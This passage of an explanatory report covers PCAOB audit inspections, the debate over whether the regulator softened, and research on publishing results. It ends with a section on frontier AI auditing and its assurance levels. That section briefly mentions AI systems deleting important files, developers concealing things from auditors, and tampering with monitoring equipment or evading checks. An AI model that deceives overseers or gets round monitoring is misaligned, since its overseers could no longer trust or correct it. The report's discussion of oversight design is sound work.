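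### The case that the regulator became softer

Kramer's suspicion comes largely from what has happened to the PCAOB since the start of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, and the Senate removed the proposal. The Board's chair, Erica Williams, lost her post in July 2025. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the Board's members, and the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026.

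The PCAOB also has less money. Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries* reports that the 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the previous one. In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), says it cut the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52% and the other board members' by 42%. Enforcement had already declined. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and financial penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million. The PCAOB finalised most of the 2025 cases before Williams left.

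The SEC has openly said it wants a different kind of inspection. Atkins called on the new Board to "usher in a new day" of "sensible, efficient oversight". In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said a fresh look at the inspection programme could "serve to avoid unnecessary inspection findings". The law firm King & Spalding quotes both men in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), which tells audit firms that "there has never been a better time" to dispute what inspectors find. King & Spalding represents audit firms in such disputes, so it has a commercial reason to encourage them.

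Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. In 2025 the Board dated all its Big Four reports 26 February and published them on 31 March. In 2026 it dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May, the PwC report 12 June and the EY report 22 July. He thinks the delays may mean that PwC or EY persuaded the Board, or less probably the SEC, to remove some findings. He notes that Logothetis, Logothetis's chief of staff and Hohl all used to work at EY, and asks whether they stayed out of any decisions about its report. He acknowledges that this is speculation.

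The timing counts against part of his theory. EY was already predicting a rate below 10% in December 2025, two months before Logothetis took office, so the new Board probably did not cause most of EY's improvement. The late dates also cannot explain the results at Deloitte and KPMG, because the Board dated those firms' reports first and their combined rate still fell from 17% to 9%.

A more gradual softening is harder to rule out. Inspectors typically examine the previous year's audits between April and August, so some were still at work when Williams left. The change in leadership could have made them more cautious about raising findings, even without instructions or a formal change to the rules.

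### The case that the audits improved

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. One of its technology executives told CFO Dive that the firm had standardised and simplified its audits worldwide, removed unnecessary steps and spent more on training and pay. The programme began in 2024, early enough to affect the audits that inspectors examined in 2025. EY began to introduce generative AI only in 2026, so the technology did not contribute to this result.

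The EY report fits this explanation. In describing EY's serious faults, inspectors cited the standard on auditing a company's internal controls 54 times in 2024 and four times in 2025. Many of the earlier faults were repetitive, such as failing to test the data that the company's managers used in their own checks, and better templates could prevent many of these at once. But citations would also have fallen if inspectors had raised their threshold for criticising work on internal controls.

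The Center for Audit Quality, the firms' trade body, sees "meaningful progress" in the results. The deficiency rate at the six largest firms halved, from 26% to 12.5%. The center's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) describes this as a 13% decline, but the drop was about 13 percentage points. The center also stresses that faulty audits rarely mean wrong accounts, since only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed at these firms led to a restatement, in which a company corrects and reissues its accounts.

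Restatements are a useful check on inspections because companies can still discover their own mistakes when inspectors are lenient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes a company that wrongly classified some convertible debt as long-term. PwC missed the error, and the company later corrected it for reasons unrelated to the inspection. But restatements are too rare, and often come too late, to show whether auditing improved in a single year.

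Two other results are evidence against a general collapse in inspectors' standards. Inspectors found serious faults in a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). However, Kramer's suspicion is specifically about the largest and most influential firms.

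Very low rates have also occurred before. Ho and Flook point out that in 2020, long before the current Board, inspectors found serious faults in only two of 53 Deloitte audits. The firms' audits probably did improve, EY's most of all, but the published figures cannot show whether a more lenient regulator also contributed to the better results.

The PCAOB could test this by giving one team of inspectors a mix of audit files from the 2024 and 2025 inspections, without telling them which inspection year each file came from or what the original inspectors had concluded. If the team found a similar drop, the improvement would be real.

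The PCAOB said little about the results at first. In March 2025 it had published a staff study of the firms' improvement alongside the reports, but in August 2026 the PCAOB (2026) only listed the new reports by date. Its staff released an update on the 2025 inspections on 22 October, after Kramer had complained about the PCAOB's silence.

### What outsiders cannot see

The regulator can drop an inspection finding at several points before publication, usually without any public record. Inspectors first send the firm a written comment on each fault, and the firm can reply. The firm later receives a draft report and has 30 days to object. The Board can then change any finding for any reason, including a disagreement about how strictly to interpret a standard.

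Once the report is final, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The SEC takes up to 30 days to decide whether to hear the case and normally up to 75 more to rule on it. It is supposed to overturn a finding only if the finding is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The Act keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. If inspectors proposed ten serious findings against a firm and the Board accepted three, the public would see only those three and couldn't tell that inspectors had proposed more.

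Even visible signs of a dispute are hard to interpret. The public version of the 2026 report on PwC has a redacted page where the firm's reply to the draft should be. The Board "routinely grants" confidentiality for comments on points it has corrected or dropped from a draft. But a firm can also request confidentiality for other comments, so the redaction does not prove that the Board removed anything.

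Appeals to the SEC are easier to detect, because the PCAOB normally publishes the report with the disputed part redacted. King & Spalding describes a December 2025 report on the firm Mancera that the PCAOB later reissued with a permanent redaction, which suggests that Mancera won its appeal. A September 2025 report on another firm, GreerWalker, remained redacted long after the SEC's normal deadline, and the PCAOB had not explained why. No redacted versions of the 2026 Big Four reports appeared, so Kramer thinks any intervention more probably came from the Board.

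King & Spalding recommends that a firm seeking a review also ask the SEC to order the deletion of any reference to redacted content, so that clients do not ask what the original finding was. If the SEC agreed, readers would no longer know that there had been a dispute.

An audit committee can find out more by asking its auditor for the draft findings and any letters contesting them, which the firm is free to share. Kramer thinks Congress could also obtain them because the Act makes an exception for public proceedings, but no court has decided whether that exception covers a congressional hearing.

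Secrecy protects firms from mistaken accusations, but it prevents an honest regulator from showing that it was honest. It may even hurt EY, which cannot easily prove that its improvement was real.

A yearly count of the draft findings that the Board and the SEC had removed would help, and it would not identify the firms or the audits. If the Board had removed about as many in 2026 as in earlier years, much of Kramer's suspicion would disappear. Congress might have to change the law to allow even this count.

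### The Board's plans

On 19 November 2026, the Board approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, 3% less than the 2026 budget. The SEC still has to approve the budget. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the Board intends to overhaul its inspections, focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, and be more open with investors and audit committees about what inspectors find. Logothetis described the plan as getting "back to the basics".

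The Board's other recent decisions have been mixed. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, but in November it created five specialist units in its enforcement division.

The staff papers of August 2026 give the clearest account of how inspections might change. The staff wrote them for the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers that the PCAOB set up in May. The PCAOB (2026) stressed that the Board had authorised their release but had not approved or adopted anything in them. Up to 19 November, its *All Auditor Updates* (2026) included no decision to adopt the new grades.

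### A three-step scale for audits

The staff propose to replace the public report's division into Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a single severity scale. Its levels roughly match the FRC's grades.

| Proposed US grade | Meaning | Closest UK grade |
|---|---|---|
| No or limited improvement required | The inspectors found no significant fault, and the file supports the auditor's opinion | Good, or limited improvements required |
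| Improvement required | There is a significant fault, but a material misstatement is unlikely and the auditor does not need to do more work to support its opinion | Improvements required |
| Audit failure / not independent | The auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion and should do more work, or it may not have been independent of the company | Significant improvements required |

In the goodwill example, the auditor who accepted the forecast for an online shop without testing it would probably get the middle grade on both scales, because other evidence in the file supported the forecast. The auditor who ignored a 10% shortfall in cash would probably get the lowest grade.

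Other audits could still get different grades on the two scales, because the FRC's lowest grade depends on whether there is doubt about the auditor's opinion, while the American one depends on whether the auditor needs to do more work. An audit with a serious gap in its evidence, but no particular sign that the opinion was wrong, might be an "audit failure" in the US and only require "improvements" in the UK. The lowest American grade also covers auditors who may not be independent, which the FRC's definitions do not mention.

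The new grades would also make American results harder to compare over time. The staff expect some of the faults that now appear in Part I.A to count as "improvement required", so the share of "audit failures" would be lower than today's Part I.A rate even if neither the audits nor the inspectors changed.

The wording of the lowest grade may matter too. "Audit failure" is a much harsher label than "significant improvements required", so a firm would have a strong reason to argue for the next grade up. Because firms would argue in private, outsiders could not tell how often they succeeded.

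### What would appear in the reports

The staff's plan would add some information to the public reports and remove some.

| Finding | Current report | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion | Public | Public, under one of the two lower grades |
| A significant weakness in the evidence that falls short of an audit failure | Not all included | Public |
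| A less significant breach of auditing standards | Public | Not reported |
| A less significant breach of the independence rules, found by inspectors | Public | Not reported |
| A possible breach of the independence rules, found by the firm itself | Public | Not reported |
| A severe or pervasive fault in the firm's quality controls | Secret at first | Secret at first, with a grade |

Removing self-reported breaches would be a noticeable loss of information. For the latest 12-month period, EY reported 105 possible breaches of the independence rules, Deloitte 110 and PwC 132. Many involved staff or partners who held investments in companies their firm audited. In 2025, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control, which concerned its trouble getting staff to report such investments.

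But there is a case for leaving these numbers out, because publishing them can embarrass the firms with the best checks. A firm that searches thoroughly will find more breaches than one that barely looks, and the PCAOB warns readers not to compare firms on this measure. It might be better to publish the numbers with a description of how each firm searches.

The grade for quality controls would depend on whether a fault is severe and whether it is pervasive. A fault that is both would be graded "critical improvement(s) required", a fault that is only one of these "improvement required", and a fault that is neither "no / limited improvement observation". BDO and the FRC disagreed about this same distinction. The FRC's annual review reported their disagreement publicly, whereas the US grade would go into the part of the report that is initially confidential.

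The public part would start with any quality-control criticisms that the Board had already published. It would also include data on restatements and the firm's own published conclusion about its controls. A reader would therefore see the firm's opinion of its current system but not the inspectors'. The staff are considering whether to issue the public and secret parts on different dates.

The staff also suggest that inspectors examine fewer audits at lower-risk firms, much as the FRC now does. A large lower-risk firm might have 10 to 25 ordinary inspections a year, plus some targeted ones, while a riskier firm would have 25 to 60. Each of the Big Four currently has 64. With only 20 inspections, the 95% interval around EY's 5% would widen from 2%–13% to about 1%–24%. A change as large as EY's would then be much harder to distinguish from luck.

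## What studies find about publishing inspection results

Inspections could improve audits even if the regulator published nothing, because firms would still learn about their faults and could still face penalties. Publication might add to that effect, or it might matter only to outsiders who use the results when choosing an auditor or buying shares. Studies of these possibilities, mainly using PCAOB data, provide fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits and mixed evidence that clients and investors react to the published results. It is much less certain that publication itself improves audits.

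### Why publication is hard to isolate

The best test would inspect two similar groups of audit firms in the same way and publish the results for only one. American data don't allow this comparison, because the PCAOB publishes Part I of its report on every firm it inspects. Firms also learn about the findings months before the public does. If a firm's audits then improve, the reason could be the findings themselves, their publication, or fear of a penalty or closer scrutiny at the next inspection.

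Part II looks more promising, since the PCAOB publishes it for some firms and not for others. But a firm that can't fix its quality controls within a year may lose clients for many reasons, whether or not those clients read the report.

Researchers also have trouble measuring the quality of an audit. They rarely see audit files, so they rely on public signs such as restatements or profits just above zero. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Daniel Aobdia, an accounting professor who spent two years at the PCAOB, checked these signs against the confidential results of 3,997 inspections from 2003 to 2012. Together, the signs explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in whether audits had serious faults. They may be somewhat better than this suggests, because inspectors look at only parts of an audit and miss some faults. Still, a study that relies on these signs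 could easily fail to detect a real improvement.

### The effect of inspection on audits

Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even if those auditors check companies listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a company might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups did not observably differ before the PCAOB's inspections began, so it is unlikely that one had been better all along.

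One of these measures, warnings about a company's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia found that such warnings were more common in audits with serious faults, perhaps because an auditor who has issued one feels safer from lawsuits and does less work. The other two measures do not have this problem. But the auditors open to inspection also faced publication and possible penalties, so Lamoreaux's comparison tests the whole regime, not inspection alone.

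There is also evidence that inspections improve audits that the inspectors have no power to examine. Many foreign auditors with a client listed in the US also audit companies listed only elsewhere, and the PCAOB cannot inspect those audits. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied such companies in 55 countries and found that their audits improved more after the auditor's first inspection than they had under the threat of one. The firms had apparently changed how they worked in general.

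In the US, every auditor of a listed company is subject to inspection, so researchers have no uninspected group to compare with. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) solved part of this problem by using the content of the inspection reports. Auditors of larger American companies must give an opinion on the company's internal controls, and the opinion must be "adverse" if the controls have a serious weakness. Adverse opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing problems. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this work more closely.

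DeFond and Lennox tested whether an audit firm issued more adverse opinions (public warnings about a company's internal controls) after inspectors had found more faults in its audits of those controls. They compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all firms in the same year. In the 2015 working version of their paper, which covers the financial years 2010 to 2013, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2% when a firm's fault rate went from the lowest tenth to the highest tenth.

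The firms gave more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts did contain misstatements at the time, which suggests they were not simply protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work, though the rise was statistically significant only at the firms with annual inspections. The study's main weakness is that inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a high fault rate may partly reflect which audits they chose. The study also can't separate the effect of the public report from that of the comments the firm had already received in private.

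### What happens after one audit passes or fails

In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), Aobdia also studied what happens to a single company's audit after an inspection. The PCAOB gave him confidential records for 2003 to 2013 that showed which companies' audits it had inspected. He also had the hours each audit team at the eight largest firms worked from 2008 to 2013.

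Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that in the year after inspectors found a serious fault in a company's audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that company's audit, and partners spent 20% more, compared with audits that the PCAOB had not inspected. Two years later, the companies were restating their accounts less often. Firms had complained that inspectors' findings were mostly about missing paperwork or differences of opinion. The extra partner hours are evidence against that complaint, because junior staff could have fixed the paperwork.

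When inspectors found a serious fault in one audit, the firm also put more hours into uninspected audits by the same partner or office. Quality improved most where the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality controls, usually in a Part II that the public could not read.

Audits that passed inspection fell in quality the next year, and firms spent fewer hours on them two years later. Passing made another inspection the following year less likely, and a firm that has just met the standard can earn more by doing only what the standard requires. Firms that specialised in the company's industry were an exception, probably because their clients expected better work.

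Both changes may partly be a return to normal, since a team that did unusually poor or unusually good work one year would probably do more typical work the next, even without an inspection. But this can't easily explain the extra hours spent on audits that inspectors didn't inspect.

The decline in effort after a pass matters because most audits pass. In Aobdia's data, 72% of inspected audits had no serious fault. At a large firm with 50 inspections a year, that rate would put about 36 audits in the group where effort later fell and 14 in the group where it rose. Aobdia still thought the overall effect of inspection was positive, partly because inspectors see only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits at each of the largest firms. He recommended more random inspections so that a team that has just passed cannot relax.

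A scale with more than one passing grade might also help, because a team could still aim for a better grade. But the FRC's public totals and the PCAOB staff's proposed top grade group good audits with those that need limited improvements, so a firm would gain little public credit for exceeding the minimum.

### Side effects on auditors and difficult clients

According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, audit teams can often predict which of their audits their own firm will inspect, and concentrate on those. The extra work makes a good rating more likely, and after a good rating the team goes back to its earlier level of effort. This matters for the FRC as it tests whether it can rely on firms' internal inspections, because the inspected audits may be better than the rest.

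Regulators' inspections seem harder to anticipate. Aobdia cites a survey of 107 partners at large firms, who said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose, or when. But a team can guess which parts of an audit inspectors will read. The FRC publishes the areas its inspectors examined most often, so auditors can learn what to fix, but also where a weakness is most likely to lower their grade.

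Extra effort can also go into paperwork. An earlier version of the study of internal inspections, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, found that extra audit hours improved companies' accounts only where the firm's inspection programme was effective. Where it was not, the hours probably went into excessive documentation. *Reforms to the Market for Audit and Assurance Services* reports that after a public regulator began inspections in Australia in 2004–05, the threat of random inspection led firms to over-document their files.

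Some of this paperwork is useful, because a reviewer cannot check a judgment that nobody wrote down. But auditors also have personal reasons to write more than is useful. Interviews cited by DeFond and Lennox suggest that a bad inspection hurts an auditor's pay and chances of promotion. Some good auditors might leave the profession because of this pressure, although a link between inspections and careers is not evidence that they do.

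Kellogg Insight reports that a serious inspection finding made a large firm more likely to drop a difficult client, such as one that would not provide the information its auditors needed. This could be a healthy response, because the company then has to explain itself to a new auditor. But if the new auditor is smaller and less experienced, the riskiest companies end up with the weakest audits. This concern applies in Britain too, where part of BDO's growth came from companies that larger firms had given up.

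Small firms may stop auditing listed companies. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* studied 158 published Part II reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of criticisms affected whether small American firms gave up their PCAOB registration. The figures do not show how many would have done so anyway. Most changes of auditor, whether dismissals or resignations, came in the first year after publication. If the firms that left were bad at auditing, investors gained, though the firms' clients had fewer auditors to choose from.

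### Whether clients react

Clients did appear to use older "peer review" reports. From the 1970s, American audit firms reviewed each other's work every three years. Their reports gave an overall opinion of the firm under review and disclosed faults in its quality controls, whereas the public part of a PCAOB report did neither.

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, compared how clients reacted to PCAOB reports and to peer reviews. They collected 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007 and 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007, and counted the listed clients each firm gained and lost in the following 12 months. They left out cases where the auditor had resigned, because they wanted to measure clients' decisions.

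| Report on the firm | Number of reports | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, no serious faults | 248 | 21% | 11% |
| PCAOB, one serious fault | 148 | 20% | 12% |
| PCAOB, several serious faults | 149 | 32% | 34% |
| Peer review, clean | 1,018 | 17% | 8% |
| Peer review, acceptable but with weaknesses | 900 | 18% | 15% |
| Peer review, unfavourable opinion | 64 | 6% | 27% |

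After an unfavourable peer review, about four times as many firms lost clients as gained them. The PCAOB results show no such pattern. Firms with several faults were more likely both to gain and to lose clients, largely because they were bigger and had more clients to begin with. After allowing for size and earlier trends, Lennox and Pittman found no statistically significant reaction to the PCAOB's reports. They concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality of audit firms after PCAOB inspections replaced peer review.

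That conclusion is too strong. The result for PCAOB reports was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that clients ignored them. On Lennox and Pittman's scale, an increase in reported weaknesses was associated with a client loss of 0.09 after the older peer reviews, and of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the method, after PCAOB reports. The margin of error for the PCAOB figures was about 0.10 either way, so clients may have reacted to PCAOB reports about as strongly as to peer reviews, or not at all.

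The sample also provides little evidence about the firms that audit most large companies, because only ten of the 545 PCAOB reports were on the Big Four. Half the firms had three listed clients or fewer, and most firms that small will neither gain nor lose a client in a single year.

Lennox and Pittman found that clients reacted roughly two to four times as strongly to faults in a firm's quality controls as to faults in its audits, and that they also reacted to the overall opinion. This suggests that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps secret the part of an inspection that clients would find most useful.

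However, firms chose their own peer reviewers, who were much more lenient than the PCAOB. Only 64 of the 1,982 reviews ended in an unfavourable opinion. Of the firms that received one and were later reviewed again, 69% had changed their reviewer, compared with 32% of the other firms. In December 2001 Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. Clients may have paid attention to unfavourable reviews partly because they were so rare.

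Clients' reactions to a report also do not prove that it is accurate. Lennox and Pittman cite research by Katherine Gunny and Tracey Zhang, who found that PCAOB reports of accounting violations helped identify firms whose clients had worse accounts, while peer reviews did not. The PCAOB's reports may have contained better information that clients were slower to use.

If clients care most about quality controls, they should react when the PCAOB publishes Part II, and earlier research found that they did. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, checked this result after adjusting for changes in each firm's market share the year before, and found no sign that clients reacted to publication. The adjustment matters because a firm that is losing clients one year tends to lose more the next.

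Buslepp and colleagues found that firms lost market share before the PCAOB published Part II. Those criticised for how they performed audits lost it after Part I came out, and those criticised for how they were managed lost it after the 12-month deadline. Buslepp and colleagues think clients already knew what Part II said. That is possible, since a firm can show its report to anyone, but clients may also have noticed the bad management themselves. Either way, publication came too late to tell existing clients much, though it could still inform investors and companies that had never used the firm.

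Clients seem to react to inspection results for their own audits. Aobdia found that a company was more likely to change its auditor after inspectors found a serious fault in its audit, and less likely to after a pass. The increase after a serious fault appeared only at the larger audit firms. The PCAOB does not tell the company the result, but according to Kellogg Insight most companies find out, often because their contracts require the auditor to tell them.

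A company may change auditor to avoid scrutiny rather than to get better work. Erinc (2021), in *Essays on the Value of Audit Quality and Auditor Transparency for Clients*, found that companies involved in accounting misconduct tended to dismiss auditors whose inspection findings might expose them. If inspectors criticise an auditor's work on revenue, for example, the auditor will probably check revenue more closely the next year, which could expose a company that is inventing sales. A regulator that judged publication by the number of clients who left would wrongly count these dismissals as successes.

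### Whether investors react

The PCAOB leaves company names out of its reports, but this does not always hide them. If an audit firm has only one listed client, anyone can work out who "Issuer A" is. Of the 545 reports that Lennox and Pittman studied, 157 were on firms with a single listed client.

A recent working paper by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, uses this accident to test how share prices react around the dates when the PCAOB publishes its reports. When investors could identify the inspected company, its shares rose after a clean report and fell after one that described serious faults, relative to what the market's movements would predict. This reaction was stronger when the PCAOB published sooner. Prices did not respond when investors could not identify the company.

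This is the closest thing to evidence on what would happen if the FRC published the grades of named audits. Investors would probably use the grades, which supports the case for naming. But the result also supports the old fear that a poor grade would lower the share price of a company whose accounts may be correct. The companies that investors could identify had auditors with few listed clients, so the share price of a large company audited by Deloitte or PwC might react differently. Analysts already study such companies closely, so they might learn less from a grade.

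Investors may also notice when auditors improve. Dee, Gunny and Strawser, in *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, studied how investors viewed companies' valuations of their investments after PCAOB reports had criticised auditors' work on such valuations. Investors appeared to trust the valuations more if the company could base them on market data, but not if they rested mainly on the company's own assumptions, which makes them the hardest to audit.

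### What publication adds to inspection

Much of the improvement in Aobdia's data could have happened without publication. The public reports did not name the companies, so few outsiders could have known which audits had failed. But the inspectors told the firms, which put more hours into those audits. The FRC's confidential reports to firms and audit committees could work the same way.

Publishing inspection findings can also put legal pressure on audit firms. Nathan Lundstrom of the University of Kansas found that PCAOB inspection reports expose firms to litigation, according to the university's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). Because the law keeps confidential inspection documents out of court, a firm has more to fear from a published fault than a private one. That could lead it to audit more carefully, write more defensive paperwork, or both.

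The natural experiment that comes closest to separating the two effects began in 2005, when the PCAOB started to inspect auditors outside the US. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied foreign companies that US regulators did not oversee but whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected. He compared them with similar companies whose auditors it had not inspected. Shroff argues that the quality of these companies' accounts improved first and that the accounts' credibility with outsiders rose later.

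It makes sense for credibility to rise after the accounts improve if inspection improves the work and publication then persuades people that it has improved. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, reports came out an average of eight and a half months after the inspection ended. But outsiders may also need time to notice better accounts, so the later rise in credibility is not conclusive evidence that publication caused it.

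The effects of penalties are even harder to separate from those of publicity. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, summarise a 2015 study that found Deloitte kept fewer clients and raised its fees more slowly after the PCAOB disciplined it. A public disciplinary action both punishes a firm and publicises its failings, so the clients may have responded to either.

Liu and Matsuno propose a mathematical model of how auditors decide how hard to work. The central relationship is simple:

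share of audits with a reported fault = chance that inspectors find and report a fault × share of audits with a fault

The published rate of serious faults cannot by itself show whether audits have improved or inspectors are reporting a smaller share of faults. If 40% of inspected audits have a serious fault and inspectors report half of those faults, the published rate is 20%. It could fall to 8%, as the Big Four's rate did in 2025, either because only 16% of audits now have a fault or because 40% still do and inspectors report only a fifth of them. Liu and Matsuno therefore plan to add data on audit teams' hours and size.

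A research plan published in February 2026, before there were any results, describes a study of how much of an auditor's effort comes from fear of the current inspection and how much from a wish to keep a clean record and avoid closer scrutiny later. The model assumes that the regulator's approach stays the same over time, which would be hard to defend for the PCAOB since 2025. It also combines the damage to an auditor's reputation and the trouble with its regulator into a single figure, so even a precise estimate would not show how much of that figure comes from publication.

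## Who would inspect the auditors of frontier AI

No public body yet inspects the auditors of AI developers the way the FRC and the PCAOB inspect financial auditors, and AI auditing itself is only beginning. But in 2026, researchers proposed a regulator modelled on the PCAOB, members of Congress drafted a licensing system, and six leading companies agreed to hire auditors before anyone had set rules for those auditors.

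### What a frontier AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use a developer's non-public information to verify its claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper counts general-purpose AI as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available.

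The auditor would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended AI behaviour, such as deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Unlike a financial auditor, who gives an opinion on one set of accounts, a frontier AI auditor has no single document to check, and a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest of the company. The developer may run an internal model with fewer safeguards than its public chatbot, or relax a filter the week after the auditor tested it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Similarly, the FRC inspects audit firms' quality management systems because one good audit file is weak evidence about the others.

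### Who does the work now and who pays

According to Brundage and colleagues, in December 2025 nobody was yet doing audits that fully met their definition. Various organisations did more limited assessments. Government bodies in the UK and the US tested some models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. METR, a non-profit research group, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues consider that review one of the first real audits, at the lowest of their levels.

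Most evaluators, like ordinary customers, could only send a model requests and read its answers. Only a few saw early versions or internal documents. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers had a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and similar organisations, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know these conditions first-hand.

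The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, given the government testing, but developers do support much of the outside work.

An investigator who depends on a company for AI credits can do only as much testing as the company will fund. For example, METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, to investigate what the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the "OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paid for the credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). This does not show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

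SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board, somewhat like an audit committee, review compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

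The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but her point is sound, because a developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm to check one narrow control that the same firm had helped to design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

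Even a conscientious AI auditor will find it hard to stay independent, because there are so few clients. Brundage and colleagues blame the failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard partly on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. BDO has thousands of UK clients and can afford to lose almost any of them, but an AI auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one.

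### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on each audit. The paper also estimates costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside testing of several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
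| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to systems' inner workings, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant records and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
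| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how sure the auditor can be, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to have at least an AAL-1 audit and the leading developers to move to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed new technology, which they thought might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

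These levels would complicate an inspector's job. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor takes what the company says largely at face value. The FRC criticised BDO and the PCAOB criticised Deloitte for much the same thing, but an inspector could not fault an AAL-1 auditor for it, because the auditor promised no more. The inspector would have to judge each audit against its stated level, so a good grade for an AAL-1 audit would mean only that the auditor had done limited work well.

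Inspection may also be too slow for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. They want auditors to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold. The FRC's results can appear about two years after the end of the financial year they cover. On that timetable, an inspector of AI auditors would mostly be reviewing audits of models that the developer had already replaced. The inspector could still learn whether the auditor's methods were sound, but perhaps too late to stop the auditor from repeating any mistakes on the next few models.

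### Two proposals for checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues do not want AI auditing to become a "checkbox exercise", and they make two proposals for keeping its quality high.

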